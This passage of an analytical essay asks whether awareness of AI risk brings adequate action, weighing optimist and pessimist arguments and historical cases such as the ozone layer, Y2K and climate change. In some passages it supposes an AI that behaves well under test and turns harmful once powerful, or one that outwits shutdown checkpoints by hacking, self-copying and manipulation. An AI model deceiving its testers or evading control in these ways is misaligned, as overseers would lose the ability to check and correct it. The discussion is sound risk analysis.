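The psychologist Steven Pinker takes roughly this view. In a passage that Swoboda and colleagues quote, he imagines a doomsday computer that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamperproof, and says the remedy is "don't build one". It would be bizarre for an engineer to choose any of those properties. LeCun likewise treats the attack on Hugging Face as the result of a design fault, poor isolation, and competent engineers can fix design faults.

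Narayanan and Kapoor explain in more detail how this might work in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that took orders so literally would fail in minor jobs long before anybody trusted it with an important one. They also consider an AI that behaves well under test and turns harmful once it has enough power. They call this kind of deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers already test for it and can examine the inside of the system, and better AI will help them detect it.

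Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, agrees that developers test their systems, need some level of safety to sell them, and react when early problems arise. But he thinks this won't be enough, because developers have strong incentives to build and release more powerful systems as fast as they can, and because it is unusually hard to measure whether an AI system is safe. If an AI could recognise a test and behave well until it ended, good results would not show that the system was safe to use.

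Tests can also fail without any deception, as several examples in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay show. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted it. The developers of an early Bing chatbot evidently didn't expect long conversations, in which it behaved erratically. Narayanan and Kapoor say that these chatbot failures were fortunately not very consequential. Such failures are evidence that engineers often find faults after release, which is tolerable if the first fault is small.

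Engineers don't always have reasons to put safety first. In the early decades of the car, people didn't consider safety the manufacturers' responsibility. Social media companies have arguably neglected it too, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is partly because the harm is hard to trace. If a car's brakes fail, it is easy to tell which company made them, but researchers still dispute what harm social media does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport in this respect and others to resemble social media.

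### Many chances to intervene

Fixing the leaking roof required every stage of the repair to succeed. Someone who expects people to stop a dangerous AI can argue that the AI would be in the same position, because it would have to get past every barrier, while people would need to stop it only once. With five independent barriers, each with a 70% chance of stopping it, the AI would get past all of them about once in 400 attempts (0.3^5 ≈ 0.0024).

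Richards and colleagues describe some of these barriers. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if machines ran the whole economy, from mining to chip-making, and people could stop that process at each step. Robots are also improving much more slowly than software. An AI could use weapons of mass destruction only if it controlled them, so people would have a chance to object when governments began building systems that gave it control.

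Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, put this case bluntly in 2016. If computers started wiping people out, he asked, wouldn't humans notice and turn them off? By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of people who would misuse it.

Swoboda and colleagues wrote the argument out so that they could test each part. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks.) In outline, it runs:

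1. A superintelligence that threatens humanity would first have to pass several checkpoints.
2. At these checkpoints, people decide whether to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to terrible weapons, and shut it down if it becomes dangerous.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. So people can prevent the disaster by making the right decisions.

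They dispute premise 3. Every barrier except the first comes after somebody has built the superintelligence, which by definition would outdo people at planning and persuasion. It might make money on the financial markets, hack into weapons facilities, or copy itself to other computers before anybody tried to shut it down. The barriers would not be independent, because a system that could outwit its owners at one could probably outwit them at the next. If all five barriers in the example held or failed together, the AI would get through 30% of the time.

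This reply relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. It is convincing about deception and hacking, but less so about physical dependence, because an AI that plans well still wouldn't have a chip factory. It might persuade people to run one for it, and Richards and colleagues do consider manipulation. They propose teaching people to resist it and giving them software that helps, as companies do against fraudulent emails. That may be enough against a fraudster, but it is hard to know whether it would work against an AI far more persuasive than any human.

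Swoboda and colleagues think the most promising checkpoint is the decision not to build a superintelligence at all. This would require people to recognise a dangerous system before they finished building it, and then cooperate to stop anyone else from building one. Recognition is hard because new models have had abilities that their developers didn't predict, and tools for studying the inside of a model sometimes give plausible but misleading explanations. Cooperation is hard too, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that campaigners requested in 2023. Amodei thought a pause made little sense at the time, which is a more charitable explanation than that the laboratories couldn't stop. But his view also shows how easily people can pass a checkpoint while believing that the real one comes later.

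The conclusion that people *can* prevent the disaster is also weaker than it sounds, because they may not do it. The owners of the leaking block of flats could have fixed their roof but didn't.

### Slow adoption and existing institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument in *AI as Normal Technology* is that society will have time to adapt. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. In their view, the benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, so even a sudden improvement in methods would not transform society overnight.

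One review of about 50 ways in which organisations use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as setting insurance premiums or judging whether someone will commit a crime, found that most still rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Safety is a major reason. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Regulators also slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices.

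"AI as Normal Technology" argues that most defences against misuse should sit where an attack lands. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but a spam filter can catch the fraudster's email whoever wrote it. The paper calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. An asteroid posed this kind of risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements effectively ruled out an impact.

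The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones set the pace. Hospitals may hesitate over a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. The boldest users are the AI companies, which face little regulation and can use their newest models for AI research immediately. If the danger starts at these companies, slow adoption elsewhere won't stop it. The attack on Hugging Face fits this worry, because nobody outside OpenAI had to adopt the agents first.

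The forecasters also think that ordinary security will fail against an AI much more capable than people. A good password protects you from most criminals, but not from a determined national spy agency. They point out that in early March 2020, some people dismissed the risk of a COVID pandemic as speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions. They argue that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if you were certain of safety. Their case depends on AI starting to improve itself rapidly within about two to ten years. They concede that if AI stays fairly limited, Narayanan and Kapoor's methods of control might work indefinitely.

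The two groups later wrote an article together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). According to its abstract, they agreed that AI would behave mostly like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, if it ever did. A few more years of slow adoption wouldn't settle their dispute, because both groups expect that.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made clear that little of the safety they expect is automatic. They write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that slow adoption explains why AI won't transform the job market quickly, but that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt it. Safety from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. In the early years of the internet, attackers gained more, and 15-year-olds could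 bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders caught up through better software, better testing and rewards for people who reported flaws.

Two of the best-known optimists want governments to help defenders catch up again, for example by testing the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and by screening orders for synthetic biological material. They think this would work better than restricting AI models, since rivals can match the best ones within months. But they call what governments have done so far "underwhelming", and say that such efforts "are not automatic; they require investment and planning". They therefore believe that society can manage the danger, but that the US government has not yet done its share.

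### What the arguments assume

Each argument holds only under certain conditions, which can be checked against what happened in other fields and what AI companies and governments do.

| Argument | Time | Incentives | Small failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists compete to solve known problems | They find an answer before anyone needs it | Safety work pays as well, in money or credit, as making AI more capable | A wrong answer shows itself harmlessly |
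| Warnings change behaviour | The danger grows slowly enough for people to react | The people who have to act gain by acting | Early signs are clear enough to alarm people |
| Engineers build safety in | Companies finish testing before release | Customers, courts or regulators punish unsafe products | Faults appear in tests or minor accidents |
| People can intervene at many points | They have time to decide at each point | No company or country gains by carrying on alone | Getting past one barrier doesn't help an AI past the next |
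| Institutions and slow adoption limit harm | The most dangerous uses spread slowly too | Organisations lose more from accidents than from delay | Early harm is local and people can recover from it |

All five arguments depend on small failures coming first, so they aren't five independent reasons for comfort. They could all fail if an AI's worst fault appeared only after it became powerful.

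## The case that discussion does not bring adequate action

Someone who trusts AI researchers to manage the danger should also believe them when they say that nobody is managing it. If your doctor tells you that she has found a tumour and knows of no treatment, you can't assume that she is treating it just because she knows about it.

Worried AI researchers also report that the problem isn't being adequately addressed. Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and most conference authors want more safety research. Bengio says that people who see no cause for worry can't offer a reliable method for controlling even today's general-purpose systems. He thinks such a method wouldn't be enough, because the world also lacks institutions that could stop a person, company or government from abusing the power of an obedient superhuman AI.

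A reader could instead defer to LeCun, who is calm because he thinks the danger is imaginary, not because he thinks his colleagues are handling it. Anyone who reasons that experts are worried and must therefore be dealing with the problem already trusts the worried experts, who call it unsolved.

This argument has two weaknesses. Researchers in most fields say their field needs more money, so a safety specialist's complaint is weak evidence, though this applies less to most conference authors, who work on other things and would be asking for money to go to someone else. Engineers are also better judges of whether a remedy exists than of whether governments will adopt one in time.

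The argument also has no force against people who never relied on the experts' word, such as those who expect prizes, customers and regulators to make AI safe. They need to hear why those incentives might fail.

### Five worried developers

Suppose five companies are developing AI, and each believes there is a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost it 1,000 units of money. Each could take a precaution, such as three more months of testing, that costs 10 units and cuts the risk by half a percentage point. The disaster would hit all five companies, so a precaution by any one of them benefits them all. That reduction in risk is worth 5 units to each company (0.5% of 1,000).

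A company that takes the precaution alone pays 10 for a benefit worth 5 to it. If all five companies take it, the risk falls to 2.5%, and each pays 10 for a benefit worth 25. The table shows how one company fares compared with when nobody takes the precaution.

| Number of cautious rivals | If the company skips the precaution | If the company takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
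| 3 | 15 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |

Skipping the precaution leaves the company 5 better off in every row. Five companies that each look after their own interests will therefore all skip it, and each will miss out on the 15 it would have gained if they had all acted, which makes this a collective action problem. The companies agree about the danger and know that they agree, but discussing it, even regularly, does not change the payoffs in the table.

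More fear wouldn't necessarily help. If all five companies raised their estimate of the risk from 5% to 20%, but the precaution still removed only half a percentage point, they would skip it. Each would take it alone if the disaster would cost each of them more than 2,000, or if the precaution were cheap enough. A government could fine any company that skipped the precaution 6, which would make taking it the better choice in every row. The companies should welcome such a fine, since all of them would take the precaution, none would be fined, and each would be 15 better off.

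The table leaves out everyone else who would suffer in the disaster. Economists call harm that falls on other people an externality, and Bengio thinks AI risks are an externality for the companies and their rich investors. He compares them to the climate damage from fossil fuels and to the side effects of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. If the companies had to count everyone's losses, half a percentage point would be worth far more than 10.

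But the example may understate how much companies can achieve by talking to one another. It assumes that each precaution reduces the risk by the same amount whatever the others do. Suppose instead that one careless company is enough to cause the disaster, so the risk stays at 5% until all five companies are careful and then drops to 2.5%. A company with four careful rivals now gains 25 and gives up 10 by joining them, so it joins. No company wants to go first, but once all five are careful, none has a reason to break the agreement. Talk is then very useful, because each company only needs to be confident that the others will act, and a statement like *Pacing the Frontier* can provide some of that confidence.

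In the original version, a company breaks the agreement as soon as it thinks nobody is looking, so the agreement needs inspections and penalties. The real situation probably has features of both versions, and governments are competing too. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

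Real executives also care about more than their company's losses. A founder who believes that a disaster would kill her children should value avoiding it at much more than 2,000, and given these numbers she would take the precaution alone. If she doesn't, the kind of self-interest in the table can't fully explain why.

### The smoke-filled room

People can fail to act on a danger even when acting would take almost no effort. In an experiment reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968), students filled in a questionnaire, either alone or in groups of three, while smoke came into the room through a vent.

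According to an online textbook from the New Mexico college CNM, students who were alone noticed the smoke in about five seconds, and 75% of them reported it within four minutes. In the groups, no one noticed it for more than 20 seconds, and only 12% of the groups (one of eight) had reported it by four minutes. Only three of the eight groups ever reported it, even after it had filled the room.

If three students each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, at least one would report it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³), but someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. In another version, the experimenters placed each student with two actors who pretended not to care about the smoke, and only 10% of those students reported it.

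One explanation is that each student checks whether the other two look worried. The others are trying to look calm because they don't want to seem silly, so each student takes their calm as a sign that the smoke is harmless. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Eight groups is a small sample, but Yudkowsky says in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that he has read several repetitions and variations of the experiment, and that the effect is large.

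Yudkowsky wrote that essay in 2017 to argue that the AI field was failing to act on signs of danger. He thinks a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but people leave the building because the alarm tells everyone at once that they can do so without embarrassment. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, because people could dispute every sign that it was near. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier for a machine than they had thought.

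He also doubted that the experts had good reason to be calm. At a panel he attended, most of the well-known AI researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. Even leading researchers can misjudge their own field badly. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

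In a reply to Yudkowsky, Grace (2021) doubts that fire alarms work as he describes. In a filmed repetition of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm was ringing too, and the participant surrounded by actors stayed put. In another film, people sitting in a room heard an alarm and waited. Many grew more nervous, and quite a few assumed that somebody would come and lead them outside if it was important, much as people may assume that a known risk is being addressed.

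Grace accepts that embarrassment makes people too slow to act on a danger, but she doesn't think it stops them from acting. Evidence builds up, discussion spreads, and a few brave people speak early and make it easier for everyone else. *Beyond fire alarms*, a summary of her essay, lists dangers that people treated with caution although there was no single moment when worrying became acceptable, including the thinning of the ozone layer, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms). Surveys can help people speak up, because someone afraid of looking foolish can cite the researchers' 5% figure instead of their own fear.

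Employees and heads of leading AI companies now talk openly about slowing down, so fear of looking silly can't be the main thing stopping those companies from doing so. This supports Grace's argument about embarrassment. But people still disagree about the evidence, which supports Yudkowsky's argument. Amodei and LeCun, for example, drew opposite lessons from the attack on Hugging Face.

Other research suggests that bystanders are more helpful than the smoke experiment implies. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied security-camera footage of public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander tried to help in nine out of ten conflicts, and usually three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). Somebody was more likely to step in when more bystanders were present.

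Each bystander may still have been less likely to help than they would have been alone. If a lone bystander helps 50% of the time, and each member of a crowd of ten independently helps 20% of the time, someone in the crowd will help 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In the smoke experiment, by contrast, the groups as a whole did worse than people on their own.

The difference may be that a fist fight is hard to mistake for anything harmless, while smoke might be steam. One bystander can also end a fight by dragging the attacker away. The danger from AI is more like the smoke, because people disagree about what they are seeing, and a single AI company that decides to be careful can't stop the other four.

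### Problems that nobody gains by solving

Researchers may avoid a dangerous problem because working on it is bad for their careers. A doctoral student, for example, might have to choose between studying how to stop chatbots from giving rude answers and how to tell whether a superhuman AI is deceiving its testers. She can measure rudeness in an afternoon and publish three papers before she graduates, while the work on deception might produce nothing in five years. She may believe that deception matters far more and still study rudeness, because she will need publications to get a job.

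If most students choose as she does, the field will publish enough papers on AI safety to impress an outsider who counts them, but learn little about the danger that most worries its researchers. Some of the easier work will help with the harder problem. People could also study deception without pressure for quick results, but only if a funder decides to pay for it.

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about systems that leave known problems unsolved. His starting point, as described in MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”*, is the stock market. If clever reasoning convinces you that Apple's shares are too cheap, you are probably wrong, because other investors would have made money by noticing first, and their purchases would have raised the price. Yudkowsky argues that the rest of society works like this only where somebody gains by fixing the mistake. Elsewhere, a cheap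 way to save thousands of lives could go unused, although many people assume that someone would already be using it.

He gives three main reasons why a mistake can last:

- The people who make a decision may gain nothing from getting it right. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was damaging the economy by keeping money too scarce. Its governors would not have become richer by changing course.
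- The people who would reward a better decision may be unable to recognise one.
- A system may be "broken in multiple places so that no one actor can make them better", in a line quoted by the blog post *Towards equilibria-breaking methods*.

All three could apply to AI safety. A customer can't easily tell a safe AI model from one that has so far avoided accidents by luck, so a company that spends heavily on safety may be unable to charge more for it. Regulators could reward the careful company, but they get much of their information from the companies. Informing customers better would not fix a weak regulator, and a stronger regulator would still have to find out which company was careful. The blog post's author hopes that a temporary disruption could push a system like this out of its bad state and let a better one form. The attack on Hugging Face may have been such a disruption, since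 *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in the same month.

Critics can object that *Inadequate Equilibria* gives outsiders an excuse for overconfidence. Almost every institution has at least one bad incentive, so a determined amateur can almost always find a reason to ignore the professionals. Airlines, for example, lose money whenever they ground an aircraft for repairs, but someone who concluded that they must be neglecting repairs would badly overestimate how often airliners crash. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, calls the book's insights into failing bureaucracies "gold". He describes its central question as when, if ever, it is rational to act as if you know better than your civilisation's leading experts.

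In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky expects some readers to spot one of his causes of failure in every field and conclude each time that they can do better. He advises building a detailed theory of the particular field first. That is sensible, but it means his list of causes can't establish by itself that any field is failing.

The objection is weaker here than in most fields. Someone who says that AI companies don't have the danger under control is repeating what many experts say, so they don't need to know better than the experts. The objection is stronger against an outsider who also says exactly what the companies should do instead.

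### Knowing about a risk and taking it seriously

In a 2004 book, the management professors Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins described "predictable surprises", disasters that catch people unprepared even though they had all the information they needed to see them coming. Typically, leaders know that the problem exists and is getting worse. Fixing it would cost money now, while the benefit would be uncertain and come later, perhaps after those leaders have retired. Often a small group also profits from leaving things as they are and lobbies against change.

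Bazerman and Watkins partly blame the ordinary human tendency to think one's own prospects are better than the evidence suggests. Bengio thinks AI developers are prone to this. Because nobody knows how large the risks are or how hard they will be to remove, a group of developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a good enough solution.

He also distinguishes between being aware of a danger, as many decision-makers now are, and taking it seriously. He asks how vividly they imagine what a catastrophe would mean, and how willing they are to take unconventional steps to prevent one. Someone who says her house has a 10% chance of burning down this year, but hasn't bought a smoke detector, is aware of the danger but isn't acting on it.

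Waiting until the danger feels real may leave too little time to act. Bengio points out that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, and nobody can rule out that AGI will arrive sooner. Yudkowsky makes a similar point with an example from Stuart Russell: if astronomers saw an alien spacecraft that would land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once. He argues that anyone who says nothing useful can be done yet should at least have a schedule for when to begin.

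People usually identify predictable surprises after a disaster, when investigators look for a memo that predicted it and often find one. Nobody looks for the memos that predicted disasters that never happened. A list of predictable surprises therefore shows that leaders can ignore a good warning, but it doesn't show what share of the warnings they ignore are good.

### When concern makes matters worse

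Fear of AI has also helped to create some of the companies that are racing to build it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated aim of making sure that advanced AI would benefit everyone. In 2021, a group who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, intending to put more weight on safety. Both are now leading frontier developers, and each gives its rivals a reason to hurry. The founder in the five-developer example may believe that disaster is less likely if her own company is ahead, in which case the more she fears it, the faster she will want to go.

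Defenders of these companies argue that somebody else would have built the same systems with less care. The companies can also set standards for the industry, as Anthropic did when Altman matched its promise to outside evaluators. Nobody knows how quickly AI would have advanced without the founders, so we can't tell whether they did more good than harm. But concern about the danger did produce more competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that concern reliably makes a problem smaller.

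The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further in *AI Safety* and argue that safety work itself may increase the eventual damage. They compare it to giving chalk to a rock climber who is four feet above the ground and certain to fall. The chalk will improve her grip and help her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

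1. AI will at some point fail badly. By a failure they mean an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you should expect the result to be.
3. You should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people take safety measures than if they don't.
4. You shouldn't do something if you expect it to make things worse.

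It follows that people shouldn't take the safety measures. Cappelen and his co-authors don't object to safety in general. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, is fine because it doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels. They offer the argument as a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is very hard to believe, and they are disturbed by how well the reasoning holds up.

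Cappelen and colleagues respond to optimists who reject the first premise because they think safety can improve quickly enough to prevent any such failure. They argue that every safety measure depends on fallible people or devices, and that the last steps towards perfect safety are the hardest, just as hitting the central tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. A powerful system can do a great deal of damage without that kind of precision. They don't expect AI to solve this by helping with safety, because its power to protect and its power to harm would both keep growing, and the power to harm would only need to be greater for a short time.

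The argument sets a high bar for safety measures. Suppose, for illustration, that a failure next year would kill 20,000 people, and that safety measures would postpone it until AI was powerful enough to kill 20 million. If you count only the first failure, the measures are worth taking only if they have a better than 99.9% chance of preventing the later failure altogether.

The argument works only if the small disaster makes people stop or change course. If companies carried on after a disaster that killed 20,000 people, one that killed 20 million could still follow, and the world would have suffered both. The smoke experiment is a reason to doubt that people would change course, so a pessimist can't comfortably rely on both the experiment and this argument.

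The argument also applies only to safety measures that, like chalk, help the climber go higher. One example is training language models on people's ratings of their answers, a method that safety researchers helped to develop and that also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Deciding not to build a more powerful system is different because it keeps the climber close to the ground, so someone who accepted all four premises could still support a slowdown.

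### What the argument leaves open

Each of these mechanisms explains how people can know about a danger and still not deal with it. This refutes the claim that awareness always leads to adequate action, but it doesn't show what happened in a particular case. A regulator may already be fining the careless company, and the doctoral student may have found a patient funder. Bad incentives and calm faces are common both in fields that solved their problems and in fields that didn't. If you knew only that three people were in a smoke-filled room, your best guess would be that none of them had reported the smoke, but in Latané and Darley's experiment someone did in three of the eight groups.

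## What other fields did about problems they knew of

Experts in other fields have known about serious problems for years before anybody solved them, and some remain unsolved. Of the five well-known cases below, only the year-2000 computer bug had a remedy in place before the harm was expected, and critics still argue that much of the repair work was unnecessary.

### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

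A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so those companies and their governments were the ones that had to act. The United States banned the gases in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985, scientists discovered the ozone "hole", a region over Antarctica with very little ozone. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) identifies man-made substances as the hole's primary cause. In 1987, 13 years after the first warning, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that originally required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out, and every country has ratified the treaty.

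Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. But the chemicals last for decades, so the ozone layer is recovering slowly. In 2022, scientists expected it to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a newer estimate for the Antarctic hole, "by the 2070s".

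The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements. It covered an average of 25 million square kilometres at its worst, according to Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026). The difference was mostly due to weather, because an unusually strong ring of polar winds prolonged the damage in 2026. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1–2 million square miles larger (very roughly 10 to 20%) if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

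The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because its drafters expected only about 0.5% to leak and thought production would fall. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) describes a study which found that use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now leaks. At current rates, the leaks could delay ozone recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Governments are also still paying for the remedy, and in November 2026 they agreed on a $695 million fund to help developing countries comply over the next three years.

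People often credit the Montreal Protocol's success to cheap substitutes for CFCs, which were developed partly because of the prospect of regulation. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and stepped it up again in 1986. A problem can therefore lack a cheap remedy because nobody has had much reason to look for one.

The Montreal Protocol prevented far worse damage, but it doesn't quite meet the definition of adequate action, which has to come before the harm. The ozone hole had already opened by the time the treaty was signed, and it will probably outlast most of the people who negotiated it. The delay was tolerable because the damage built up slowly and the ozone layer can repair itself.

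### The year-2000 computer bug

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. A pension program calculating the age of someone born in 1935 would have got 64 in 1999 (99 − 35) but −35 in 2000 (00 − 35). The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but most organisations ignored it because they expected to replace their software long before 2000.

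Each organisation had to find and correct the dates in its own systems. The US Social Security Administration started in 1989, and most others started in the second half of the 1990s. Estimates of the worldwide cost run from about $300 billion to $600 billion. On 1 January 2000, planes flew and the power stayed on, but a few systems failed. The Pentagon lost the use of some spy satellites for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, giving more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

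People disagree about whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster or whether none was coming. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending was wasted. Italy, Russia and many small businesses had done far less than the United States, and they also had few serious problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that these places depended less on computers, or benefited from work that others had paid for, since a company that corrected its software could sell the corrected version everywhere.

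Quiggin's comparison is good evidence that the most expensive programmes checked many systems that would have kept working anyway. It is weaker evidence that nobody needed to do anything, because engineers found real faults when they set systems' clocks forward. Nobody could tell in advance which faults would matter, so some of the wasted effort may have been justified for the sake of certainty. If the sceptics are right, though, experts exaggerated the danger, and the bug can't be used as an example of awareness preventing a disaster.

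### Climate change

In 1979, a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney told the US government that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Governments agreed on a first climate treaty in 1992 and on the Paris Agreement in 2015. Cutting emissions depends on nearly every government and company, and on billions of people who drive, heat their homes and eat meat.

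Researchers have measured the scientific consensus on climate change by counting papers. In 2004, the historian Naomi Oreskes looked at 928 abstracts and found none that rejected the view that people are warming the planet. In 2013, John Cook and colleagues sorted 11,944 abstracts. About two-thirds took no position on the cause, and 97% of the rest agreed that people were causing the warming.

Critics objected that the 97% leaves out most of the papers, because their abstracts took no position. But scientists rarely use an abstract to restate what their readers already accept. When Cook's team asked authors to rate their own papers, far more of the papers took a position, and 97% of those again agreed. This consensus that humans are causing the warming is much firmer than anything surveys have found among AI researchers about extinction. It doesn't establish how bad the results will be or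 what governments should do.

The world emitted about 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1990. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects about 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, two-thirds more than in 1990. That would be 0.4% less than in 2025 and the first annual fall since the pandemic year of 2020. Emissions are falling partly because the war in Iran made oil expensive, and one of the researchers told reporters that they would probably rebound when the oil crisis ended, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026). Total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, are projected to rise to 43.3 billion tonnes.

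The gap between what countries have pledged and what is needed is even larger. The world would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to keep the overshoot of the 1.5°C limit as small as the UN's experts think possible. If every country kept its latest pledge, the cut would be 11% to 15%, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Under current policies, warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100.

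People have still done a good deal about climate change. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. Cheap substitutes for fossil fuels have arrived, but decades after the warning. People have been doing something about climate change every year since 1992, yet the amount of carbon dioxide in the air has kept rising.

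### Weak studies in psychology

The statistical power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. In 1962, the psychologist Jacob Cohen calculated the power of the studies that one leading journal had published in 1960. For medium-sized effects, the median was 46%, so a typical study had a slightly less than even chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

The remedy was a larger sample, and Cohen later published tables of the sample sizes needed. Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer checked the 1984 volume of the same journal's successor for their 1989 paper "Do Studies of Statistical Power Have an Effect on the Power of Studies?" They found a median power of 37%, and a mention of power in only two of the 64 experiments. In 2016, Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath reported on reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. Average power to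 detect small effects was 24%, with no sign of improvement over the period.

This case counts against the view that experts fix the problems they know about, because the people who knew could also act, without needing a treaty or facing a hostile industry. But the researcher bears the expense of a larger sample, while everyone who reads the literature benefits. By the usual standards, a psychologist comparing two groups needs about 64 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect, and about 393 in each for a small one. With the volunteers needed for the larger study, a colleague could run six of the smaller ones and would probably find something to publish.

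In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories that publish more train more students who go on to run laboratories, and those students use the methods they learned. Weak methods that help a laboratory publish more therefore spread, even if every researcher is honest and nobody chooses them to advance a career.

Reform began in earnest in the early 2010s, about fifty years after Cohen's paper, when attempts to repeat well-known findings started to fail. In 2015, a large group of psychologists reported that they had repeated 100 published studies. The results were statistically significant in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repetitions. Some journals now accept a study before the researchers know the results, so acceptance doesn't depend on a positive finding. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 44% of such papers confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary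 papers. Sample sizes in social and personality psychology have also grown. Smaldino and McElreath's figures stop in 2011, so they don't cover these changes. Fifty years of warnings had achieved little until journals began to change what they rewarded.

### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints so that burning gas couldn't escape. In November 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the rings. The design didn't allow for any erosion. Managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, could have stopped flying until they had a better joint.

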